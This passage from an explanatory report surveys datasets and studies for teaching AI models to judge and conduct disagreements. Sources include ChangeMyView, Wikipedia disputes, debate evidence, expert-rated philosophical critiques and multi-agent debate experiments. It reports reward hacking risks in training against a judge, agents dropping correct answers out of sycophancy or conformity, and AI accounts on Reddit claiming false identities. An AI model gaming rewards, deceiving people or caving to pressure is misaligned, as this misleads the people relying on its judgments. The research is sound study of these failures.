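| Neural network reading it message by message | 0.37 |
| The same network, with edit summaries | 0.40 |

The best model did over three times as well as guessing, but its score of 0.40 means that most of the disputes it flagged had not escalated. The test set contained only 46 escalated disputes, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The model missed some disputes that seemed to be over until another edit restarted them.

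Rudeness was a poor predictor of whether a dispute was constructive. De Kock and Vlachos suggest that some messages that look toxic out of context are spirited discussion, and that questioning someone's credentials can help settle a dispute. Filtering this archive by toxicity score would barely increase the share of constructive disputes.

### Labelled replies, debate evidence and peer reviews

*DEBAGREEMENT* (Pougué-Biyong, Semenova and colleagues, 2021) provides 42,894 comment-reply pairs from five Reddit forums, on Brexit, climate, Black Lives Matter, the Democrats and the Republicans. Paid annotators marked each reply as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. They marked about 17,000 replies, or 40%, as disagreeing.

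This label identifies a disagreement but not whether it went well. It is also hard to apply. Annotators were unanimous on only 33% of pairs, and Pougué-Biyong and colleagues dropped the pairs on which fewer than two thirds agreed. They kept only the first reply because longer threads between people with different opinions often turned into insults. They also removed every comment with a link, although Tan and colleagues had found that arguments with links were more likely to change minds. The dataset is therefore better suited to training a model to find disagreements elsewhere than to teaching one how to respond to them.

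Competitive debating has produced much more text. American debaters read out "cards", excerpts from articles and books that are each headed by a one-sentence claim called a tag. Many teams upload their cards to a shared site so that opponents can prepare. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) contains 187,386 of these cards. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) expands this to about 3.5 million documents from 2014 to 2022. Because many teams use the same evidence, a version without near-duplicates has about 756,000 entries.

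OpenDebateEvidence contains cards, which are material for arguments, but it has no speeches, and none of its columns gives the result of a round. Roush and colleagues suggest using the number of copies of a card as a rough sign of quality. One card, tagged "Biodiversity loss causes human extinction" and taken from an article by a staff writer, has 122 copies. Debaters found it useful, but that doesn't make it true. They often write the tag first and then look for a source to fit it, so a card may leave out what the source said on the other side. Roush and colleagues also had a language model rate 85,600 cards on qualities such as how well the evidence would survive predictable counter-arguments, but they warn that nobody has checked these ratings against expert judgement at scale.

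Peer reviews with author replies have some advantages over all of these. Some machine-learning conferences publish the reviews of each paper, the authors' replies and the final decision. The participants know the subject, the objections are specific, and a reviewer who finds a reply convincing can raise the paper's score. If the site keeps both the old and new scores, they record the reviewer's opinion before and after the exchange. But a reviewer can also raise a score to match the other reviewers, or leave it unchanged because they didn't read the reply. The authors want the paper accepted, which gives them a reason to concede small points and defend large ones whatever they privately think. The final decision also depends on how many papers the conference has room for.

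The table compares the four datasets with the record described in the previous section.

| Part of the record | ChangeMyView | WikiDisputes | DEBAGREEMENT | OpenDebateEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and challenge | Yes | Yes, partly in edit summaries | Yes, up to 100 words each | Evidence for both sides, not paired |
| Later replies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change of mind | Delta | No | No | No |
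| Reason for the change | Explanation with the delta | No | No | No |
| Correct answer | No | No | No | No |
| Quality ratings | No | No | No | By a language model, for some cards |

### What a builder would have to add

None of the four has an answer key, and people sometimes change their minds to a wrong view. If the model from the opening example had posted on ChangeMyView that 18 − 12 is 6, it would have awarded a delta to the user who counted both endpoints. A builder could keep only discussions that depend on a checkable fact and look up the answer, but this would discard most arguments about values and policy.

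The archives also don't record what each person believed and had read beforehand. A poster who goes from 90% sure to 70% may award the same delta as one who reverses position. An argument can also succeed because the poster had never heard it, then be recorded as a failure with someone who heard it years ago and knows the standard reply. Researchers who run their own discussions can avoid this by asking participants for their views in advance.

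Debate evidence has a different problem, because tournaments assign the sides. A debater who argues that capitalism will cause extinction may not believe it, and nobody in the round gains by conceding. Such material may help train a model to find the best evidence for a view, but it contains no examples of when to give one up.

These datasets represent topics and people unevenly. The Brexit part of DEBAGREEMENT has 15,745 pairs from only 722 users. Roush and colleagues report that successful debate teams have increasingly cited postmodernism, critical theory and a few related fields, so left-wing thinkers dominate parts of the collection, although anarchists are relatively absent. If a builder splits such data at random, the same users and topics will appear in both the training and test sets, and a model can do well on the test by recognising them.

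Finally, the discussions may be in a model's training data. ChangeMyView and Wikipedia's talk pages have been public for years, and Reddit has licensed its content to Google and OpenAI. A model that picks the winning argument in a 2014 discussion might have memorized which comment received the delta. Testing on discussions from after the training data ends would solve this, but recent forum posts are more likely to contain text written by a language model.

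### How classifiers do on unfamiliar data

Someone building a training set from millions of comments cannot read them all, and would probably train a classifier to find arguments or disagreements. Such classifiers often work well on the dataset they were trained on but badly on others.

In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested this on the task of deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. They reviewed 52 datasets and selected 17, with sentences from sources including ChangeMyView, Wikipedia talk pages, student essays, medical abstracts and presidential debates. They drew 1,700 sentences from each dataset, half of them arguments. They used BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP, four language models of an older and smaller type than today's chatbots. WRAP had extra training to recognise arguments on any topic.

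They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on all 17. They measured macro F1, which averages a model's performance on arguments and non-arguments. Guessing would score about 0.5. When the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best models averaged 0.79. On other datasets, 97% of the scores were below 0.79, 62% below 0.65, and 8% below 0.5.

Feger and colleagues then tested what the models had learned. They deleted punctuation and words such as "the", "against" and "because", which removed about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". This removed most of the signs that someone was giving a reason but kept the topic. If a model had learned what an argument looks like, its score should have fallen sharply.

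| Source of the test sentences | Trained on the same dataset | Same dataset, with words deleted | Trained on the other 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | 0.67 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 0.65 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.54–0.59 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.89 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Mixed sources on eight topics | 0.79 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.67–0.70 |
| CreateDebate, a debating site | 0.96 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.51–0.57 |

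The first column of scores shows the best of the four models, and the ranges cover all four. The deletions made little difference on most datasets, so the models must have relied largely on topic words. CreateDebate is the exception because its builders labelled sentences by five expressions: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". Models learned to spot these almost perfectly, but that helped little on other datasets.

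Shortcuts are only part of the explanation, because the builders of the 17 datasets also defined an argument in different ways. A model can therefore score worse on a new dataset for applying the old definition correctly. Average scores rose from 0.56–0.61 when the models trained on one dataset to 0.63–0.66 when they trained on 16 and were tested on the remaining one. WRAP did best in both cases and lost the most when the words were deleted, which suggests that it had learned more about how people express reasons. Feger and colleagues did not test large modern models, which may generalise better.

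DEBAGREEMENT reports more encouraging results across topics. A model trained on four of its five Reddit forums did about as well on the remaining forum as a model trained on that forum, and often better. On Black Lives Matter it scored 71%, compared with 58% for the model trained on that forum, though the other four forums also provided far more examples. But the skill did not carry over to a different style of writing. Pougué-Biyong and colleagues also tested models on Perspectrum, a collection of formally worded claims and responses, using only the agree and disagree labels. A model trained on the Reddit pairs was right 78% to 84% of the time on Reddit but 58% of the time on Perspectrum, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 53%. A model trained on Perspectrum scored 91% there and between 54% and 58% on Reddit.

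Another of their tests suggests why. On the Brexit forum, a model given only the reply scored 60.7%, and one given both the reply and the comment it answered scored 62.4%. The model could mostly recognise disagreement from how people on Reddit express it, with little need to work out what they disagreed about.

Roush and colleagues report better transfer for a different task. After fine-tuning on a million debate cards, a small Llama model also wrote summaries of US legislation that shared more words with the official ones, and its score rose from 42.4 to 48.2 out of 100. But summarising a document is very different from judging a dispute. De Kock and Vlachos expect their findings about Wikipedia to apply to other platforms, but they tested their models only on Wikipedia. Anyone searching a new forum for good disagreements should therefore first label a sample from it to check that the classifier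 works there.

### Consent and licensing

Legal restrictions can apply to the use of public posts. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, claiming that Anthropic had scraped Reddit's content to train its models. The case rests mainly on Reddit's user agreement, which restricts scraping for commercial use. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims, which would belong in federal court. A federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to a California state court in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not* (2026).

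In September 2026 a San Francisco judge largely rejected Anthropic's attempt to have Reddit's suit dismissed (Berg, *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*, 2026). The claims for breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition can go ahead. Anthropic won in part on the claims for unjust enrichment and trespass, though Reddit may amend them. The judge has not decided whether Anthropic is liable (National Law Review, *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth*, 2026).

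Reddit is also suing SerpApi, a scraping company, and Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used the scraped content. This suit relies on a different law, which forbids bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted work. A federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss the case in mid-2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Set For Worst Day On Record* (2026) describes the suits as part of Reddit's effort to sell access to its discussions. A company that trains on ChangeMyView without a licence therefore risks being sued, even if it copies the posts from an old research dataset.

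A licence from Reddit settles the company's claim, but it does not mean that the people who wrote the posts agreed to this use. ChangeMyView users have particular reason to care, because in April 2025 the community's moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly used AI-controlled accounts to argue with them for months. Some accounts claimed false identities, including that of a rape survivor. After protests, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The experiment is also a problem for dataset builders, because a language model wrote some of the comments that earned deltas in those months.

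Permission to share text may not cover everything attached to it, as a dataset of debate evidence shows. Roush and colleagues had permission from the site that hosts the evidence, and debaters who upload there agree to free reuse. The 2024 release shortened debaters' names to two letters, but another column contained file names with their full surnames and schools. More than half of the entries came from high-school debates, so many of the debaters were probably minors. Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, removed it in late May 2026. It returned at the end of July without 26 columns that identified people or could help identify them.

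Roush and colleagues concede that the original release was wrong to link names, schools and rounds in a single table, even though each fact was already public. They also say that some critics were really objecting to the use of language models in debate. The new version is safer but not anonymous, since anyone can search for a card's text on the original site and find the team that used it. Roush and colleagues say the deletions do little harm to research on single arguments. The deletions do more harm to research on disagreement, because the deleted columns named each round and the opposing team. A researcher could have used them to match the two sides' evidence and look up who had won.

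## Judging arguments where there is no answer key

An archive such as ChangeMyView shows which arguments changed people's minds, but not whether those arguments were good. A dataset builder can check the answer to a dispute about a sum or a family's fuel use, but not to one about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory or whether people have free will. Many questions in AI safety are also hard to check, because they concern systems that nobody has built yet. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use the term "conceptual questions" for questions like these, which have no accessible answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by arguing.

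Cooper and her co-authors avoid the need for an answer key by having experts rate critiques of a position instead of its conclusion. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could reply that it clashes with our intuitions about the trolley problem, where how a death comes about seems to matter as well as how many people die. Or he could reply that it is hard to apply when the amount of wellbeing is infinite. If Alice has said that she is only considering finite cases, the second objection is nearly irrelevant, and we can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

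Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't easily justify this approach in theory. Their evidence for it is that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet opponents often agree about which arguments are important. But the raters have to judge how much damage an argument does, and people can agree that an argument is important without agreeing on that.

### What the experts rated

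The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Most of the positions come from books, magazines, blogs and forums. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings in total, but one of them, Emery Cooper, gave 946 and was the only rater for at least 600 of the critiques.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

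| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader tell what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to an argument? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one point? |
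| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

The instructions rule out some easy ways to sound convincing. Raters give a critique no credit for strength for saying that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, or for merely saying that a position fails to justify its claims. They also give little credit for a point that anyone who held the position would already know, such as that a proposed policy might have some downside.

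### Two critiques that look alike

Many philosophers think that facts alone can never prove that someone ought to do something. One position in the dataset rests on the following argument, which is meant to bridge this gap between "is" and "ought".

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

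On this view, both premises are purely descriptive, since one is that a woman holds a belief and the other is that her beliefs are true. The conclusion follows logically and is a moral claim.

Two of the critiques begin with the same words, and both accept that the argument is valid but deny that it gets from "is" to "ought". One of them then says that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave that critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 contains the word only because it reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thought nobody had any moral obligations could still accept the premise, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

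According to the other critique, the "ought" is hidden in premise 2. For the conclusion to follow, premise 2 must mean, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument has a moral premise after all. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. A philosopher who thought some other argument could derive an "ought" from an "is" might well have given the same ratings.

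Claude Opus 4 gave the critique of premise 1 a score of 0.9 and called it excellent. It correctly wrote that the premise only describes a belief, but then added that the belief's content brings in an "ought" anyway. The score was one of its largest errors on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider the error fairly typical, because the model reached its verdict after little reasoning. Worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

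This pair would make a very good training example. The critiques share a topic, a tone and an opening sentence, so a model has to interpret the premises to tell them apart.

### Turning ratings into scores

Testing or training a model on these ratings requires a formula for how far the model's ratings are from the experts'. Cooper and colleagues always multiply strength by centrality in such a formula, and the product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, someone who had been certain of the position should now be 75% confident.

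The scores for centrality and strength are multiplied because two raters can agree about a critique overall and still divide the credit differently between the two. One critique in the dataset objects that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still requires voters to think strategically. Emery Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall.

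Such differences arise when a critique's target is unclear. Suppose a critique shows that approval voting fails some test and wrongly insists that the test is essential. If the target is the claim that approval voting passes every essential test, the critique is central but weak. If the target is only the claim that approval voting passes this test, the critique is strong but not central. The product of centrality and strength is low in both cases.

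One of their two scoring functions checks whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Take two critiques whose overall ratings from the human are *r*₁ and *r*₂, where *r*₁ is higher, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the model's ratings. The model's loss on this pair is:

- 0 if *m*₁ > *m*₂;
- *r*₁ − *r*₂ if *m*₁ < *m*₂;
- (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/2 if *m*₁ = *m*₂.

The losses are averaged within each position and then across positions. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02, while reversing the two about Aunt Dahlia gives a loss of about 1.

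The other function uses all the dimensions. Writing Δ for the absolute difference between the model's rating and the human's, the loss is:

0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(strength × centrality) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

If the human rated clarity below 0.5, the loss is 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.5 Δ(clarity), because the other ratings mean little when the rater can't understand the critique.

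For the critique of premise 1, Claude Opus 4 differed from Emery Cooper by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and matched her on everything else. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, which is very high. The ranking function would have assigned no loss to the same mistake if Opus had rated the good critique above 0.9. A judge like that could still pick the better of two responses for preference training, but it would be a bad source of rewards for single responses.

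A simpler measure such as squared error would have favoured models that kept their ratings close to the average. The average overall rating is a little over 0.3, and only a few leading models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving that rating every time.

### How far the raters agreed

To test agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two others rated some of the critiques. They first worked without seeing one another's ratings. Then they spent seven or eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. The table shows how far each set of ratings was from the group's final average, measured with the function that covers all the dimensions.

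| Ratings | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison is biased in the humans' favor, since each rater's final scores are part of the average, and people who have argued for eight hours may converge partly to end the argument. A fairer comparison uses the ratings that Emery Cooper gave before any discussion. The other humans agreed with those ratings more than GPT-5 did, but not by a huge margin. On the 209 critiques that she and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, his loss was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters had losses of 0.159 and 0.151 on the critiques they shared with her, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5.

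Emery Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's. Her first ratings were 0.123 from the group's final average, and her revised ones were 0.077 from it. She also had model ratings to look at, but felt they helped much less than rechecking. A builder who can't hold long meetings could therefore gain a lot by asking each rater to take a second look.

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to a gap of 0.3 or less. Three remained large, including one about a critique of the view that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique's argument is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall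 ratings of this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on whether the rater shared that intuition.

A critique's strength can also depend on what the reader already knows. One critique argues against the position that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. It appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers know of serious objections to them. The raters tried to balance the critique's initial appeal against what they knew about those objections, and did not always weigh the two in the same way.

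In the most encouraging result, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. The approach needs this kind of agreement, but the result is only one case, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

### How well models judge

Cooper and colleagues compared models' ratings with Emery Cooper's on 856 pairs of critiques, using a ranking loss where lower is better. Random ratings scored 0.173, GPT-4o 0.146, Claude Opus 4.1 0.090 and GPT-5 0.080. The margins of error were around 0.02, so the order of the top few is uncertain, but newer and larger models generally did better.

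Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, usually made little difference. Ten comparisons tested a model with extended reasoning against the same or a closely related model without it. Reasoning lowered the loss in six, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one, and no change was larger than 0.015. Cooper and her co-authors suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it does not carry over to philosophical arguments.

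Another possible explanation is that their standard prompt told every model to think step by step, so the comparison may have been between long and short reasoning rather than between reasoning and none. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking loss of 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.065 when it gave only a number. The test was small, but it suggests that reasoning may help the newer models somewhat.

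*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, the main score is now the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. In August 2026 the best models were still well below 85, but Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to start reaching it within about a year.

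### What the ratings cost

A rating takes about 5 to 15 minutes if the position and critique are short. At that speed, the original 1,458 ratings would have taken between 120 and 365 hours, or three to nine weeks of full-time work. The true figure must be higher, because some ratings took over 30 minutes, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. The estimate also leaves out the time spent finding positions, writing critiques and checking ratings. The two meetings alone took at least 28 hours of the raters' time, or more than half an hour per critique.

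At the same speed, one person would need two to six years to rate 50,000 critiques once each. Earlier datasets, such as those from IBM's Project Debater, were cheaper because crowd workers rated arguments of one or two sentences on a single scale. But a rater who can't see why the critique of premise 1 fails would add noise where the expert ratings are most useful.

### Using the ratings as a reward

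Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could do well on their dataset for bad reasons. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Raters could not see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when it was a model. A judge trained on these ratings might learn to recognise the researchers' style, and a model trained to score well with that judge would learn to imitate it.

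The dataset also has few positions with both good and bad critiques. Only 279 positions have two or more critiques, and for many of these, all the critiques are bad. There are 856 usable pairs, about a fifth as many as Tan and colleagues assembled from ChangeMyView, though experts have rated each one.

Subjectivity matters more in training than in testing. If a position depends entirely on God's existence, and a critique simply denies that God exists, the rater has to take a side. Since most ratings come from one person, a model could learn her views on such questions along with her ability to judge arguments. One precaution would be to train only on critiques that several people had rated similarly.

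Under the rubric, adding a failed argument to a good critique usually leaves strength times centrality unchanged. A model rewarded only for that product could learn to list twenty objections to raise the chance that one works. The reward should therefore also depend on correctness and dead weight, or on the overall rating, which accounts for both.

At least one group has trained a model on the data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate critiques with a single digit from 0 to 9. The model assigns a probability to each digit, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. Training moves the probabilities toward a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so the model is penalised less for a digit close to the expert's than for one far away. This training doesn't require the expert's written reasoning,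 which the dataset mostly lacks.

The researchers trained the model five times, holding out different critiques for testing each time. Its ranking improved every time, and closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the experts had rated some critiques 0.1 or lower. The original model gave 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones a score of at least 0.9. The trained model gave none of them a score that high.

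This could just mean that the model had learned to distrust the style of language models. To check, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and the gains remained. The gains were less reliable when the critiques were in Mandarin, where the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five runs. Longer training widened the trained model's lead in the only run where the researchers tried it, but that model had already beaten the original in Mandarin. Loss in Mandarin fell from 0.098 for the original model to 0.084 after the usual training and 0.055 after the longer training. In English, it fell from 0.111 to 0.076 and 0.053.

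The skill therefore carried over to new critiques, new wording and, less reliably, another language. But all the test critiques came from the same collection, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the judge would handle a writer who was trying to fool it. Training a model to write arguments that score well with the judge would create such a writer. The researchers call this training the next step and expect a major challenge to be reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without reasoning better.

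Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used a later version of the dataset only as a test. They trained models to be cautious about gambling with their own resources and wanted to know whether this had damaged other abilities. They made twelve versions of each model, with different descriptions of the cautious character, and had them rate 747 critiques.

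| Model | Loss before training | Loss after training, twelve versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.355 | 0.341 to 0.357 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.318 | 0.310 to 0.324 |

All the changes were within the margin of error. One comparison version, however, got measurably worse on both models. Dhoot and colleagues had trained it to play the keeper of a small-town mineral museum, which has nothing to do with risk or philosophy. The decline shows that unrelated training can make a model a worse judge, and that the dataset can detect this. None of the training involved disagreement, so the experiment didn't test whether practice at arguing would make a model a better judge.

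### Checking the form of an argument

The Argunauts project avoids the cost of experts by rewarding models for arguments that pass automatic checks. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes exercises in which a model marks the claims in a passage, maps which claims support or attack others, or rewrites an argument as premises and a conclusion. In the hardest exercises, the model also translates each sentence into formal logic.

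One passage is about Super PACs, American groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. The model answer reconstructs its argument roughly as follows.

1. Super PACs are reshaping the election system.
2. Super PACs greatly increase the power of their contributors.
3. If organisations that greatly increase their contributors' power are reshaping the election system, then organised moneyed interests are gaining power.
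4. Therefore, organised moneyed interests are gaining power.

In logical notation, the premises are ∃*x*(*Rxa* ∧ *Fx*), ∀*x*(*Fx* → *Gx*) and ∃*x*(*Rxa* ∧ *Gx*) → *Ha*, and the conclusion is *Ha*. A program can check that the formulas are well formed, that the conclusion follows and that no premise is irrelevant. When an exercise asks for both a map and a marked-up passage, the program also checks that the two match. It turns its findings into preference pairs and into error messages that help the model revise its answer. Each check costs almost nothing, so the project can generate far more training examples than a team of experts could rate.

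The exercise could also help find cruxes. The model has to add premise 3, which does not appear in the passage, to make the argument valid. Someone who accepts the first two premises but rejects the conclusion must reject premise 3, so the parties know what to discuss.

But the program can't check whether premise 3 is true, or whether the formulas mean the same as the sentences. A model could make almost any argument valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The project's author recognises that such rewards raise the risk of reward hacking.

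Aunt Dahlia's argument would pass the test of validity, a point granted in both critiques. The good critique and the bad one differ on whether premise 2 makes a moral claim, and settling that requires understanding what the premise means. Automatic checks could still save money by removing badly formed arguments before an expert rates the rest.

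## Generating disagreements with models

When there are too few good exchanges between people, researchers can have language models write more. Models will argue about any topic, including questions with known answers, and researchers can ask for each model's position beforehand. The exchanges also cost little to generate. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 4 expanded a small sycophancy test of 100 debates and 200 questions that each contained a false assumption. After Claude removed duplicates and weak examples, 7,161 debates and 6,914 false-assumption conversations remained.

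### The usual pipeline

1. Choose a question, preferably one with an answer key.
2. Create a disagreement. The builder can collect private answers from several models and keep the questions on which they differ, or assign the sides. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) assigns them by giving two models opposed personas. Abbasloo and Cheng use only one model, which argues against its own answer.
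3. Run the turns. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, each model reads the other's message and replies without repeating old arguments. If an argument has changed its view, it should say so. It must end with the option it now favours, so that a program can follow any change. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses stricter rules. A program works out which kinds of reply suit each sentence, such as a contradiction, and a model writes three candidates for each kind.
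4. Filter. Another model usually scores the result. In *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), output that fails gets one more attempt, and the builders discard it if it fails again.
5. Label. The builder records each party's first and last answers, who changed, and whether the change was for the better.

*Illusion of Alignment* also shows how a builder can know the crux of a dispute. Its pipeline sets the points of disagreement before generating any dialogue. At least one disagreement concerns a word that both participants use but understand differently. They may not debate this difference openly, so the dialogues could help a model learn to find hidden cruxes, but not to answer a challenge.

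### Agreeing too soon

Models that start with different answers often stop disagreeing for no good reason. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) calls this sycophancy between agents (the models in a discussion) and defines it as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. In the paper's experiments, two or three agents, each running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3-70B, answered multiple-choice questions, then read one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds.

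Yao and colleagues looked at debates in which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right. Their disagreement collapse rate is the share of these debates that did not end with every agent right. On common-sense questions, the rate was 82% for two copies of Qwen and 86% for two copies of Llama. With three copies, it fell to 43% for Qwen and 49% for Llama.

These figures overstate how often agents gave in, because they include debates in which the agents were still divided at the end. To look at the concessions themselves, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score each agent from 0 to 100 on how far it echoed the others without reasoning of its own. Agents with higher scores also gave up right answers more often (correlation 0.90). Some of this correlation is automatic, since an agent that never changes its answer should score low on both measures. The debate prompt may also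 have encouraged agreement, because it presented the other agents' solutions "as additional advice" and included no request for criticism.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found similar behaviour in teams of ten copies of a small model. Agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round up to 85.5% of the time. On hard questions in science, logic and accounting, teams of Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.7% after debating and 66.7% when each agent revised its answer alone. On hard arithmetic problems, the teams scored 58.8% when agents read one another's solutions and 63.2% when they read solutions to unrelated problems. The unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic, but the relevant ones should have helped more.

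### Conformity, persuasion and second thoughts

An agent that changes its answer after reading someone else's may have found the argument convincing, followed the crowd, or been about to change anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Five copies of GPT-4o privately answered 4,900 questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. On nearly all of those, each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from its private answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasons.

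| When the agent changed its answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Not alone, but on seeing the others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only on seeing the others' reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The last two rows count only switches to an answer that another copy had given. In 37% of 5,200 cases, an agent changed its answer even with no other agent to agree with. Among the agents that had kept their answer when alone, 29% switched after seeing other answers without reasons, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. Even these switches corrected slightly more answers than they made wrong. The switches that happened only when agents saw reasons made slightly more answers wrong than they corrected, so a switch that depends on an argument isn't necessarily an improvement.

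To show that an argument changed a model's answer, the builder therefore needs to record the model's private first answer and also have the same model reconsider alone. Of the 2,436 changes agents made after seeing the others' answers, 55% came from agents that also changed their answer when alone. The comparison should use the same wording, because the instruction itself affects how often agents change their answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

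Hao and colleagues then tested whether bad arguments would persuade models. They assigned each model a correct answer and showed it a message from one other agent that supported a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| Content of the message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
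| A claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so models would give in less often in ordinary debates. General text made GPT-4o more likely to give in and DeepSeek less likely. The plausible wrong argument was the most effective message for all three models. It was also longer than the others, which may explain part of its effect.

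### Making models less agreeable

One remedy is to tell the agents how readily to agree. Yao and colleagues wrote prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" who values independent reasoning to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony ahead of accuracy. When two copies of Qwen debated common-sense questions, accuracy was 83.6% without these prompts and ranged from 82.0% with two peacemakers to 83.9% with the best combination. The gain of 0.3 points could easily be luck, because they tried 45 combinations on the same questions. The prompts mattered more when Qwen debated Llama, where accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest with two troublemakers.

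Hao and colleagues gave the 20% of agents most likely to switch answers an instruction to think independently. This reduced switches from right to wrong by 1.4 percentage points, but also switches from wrong to right by 2.1 points. Accuracy did not detectably change.

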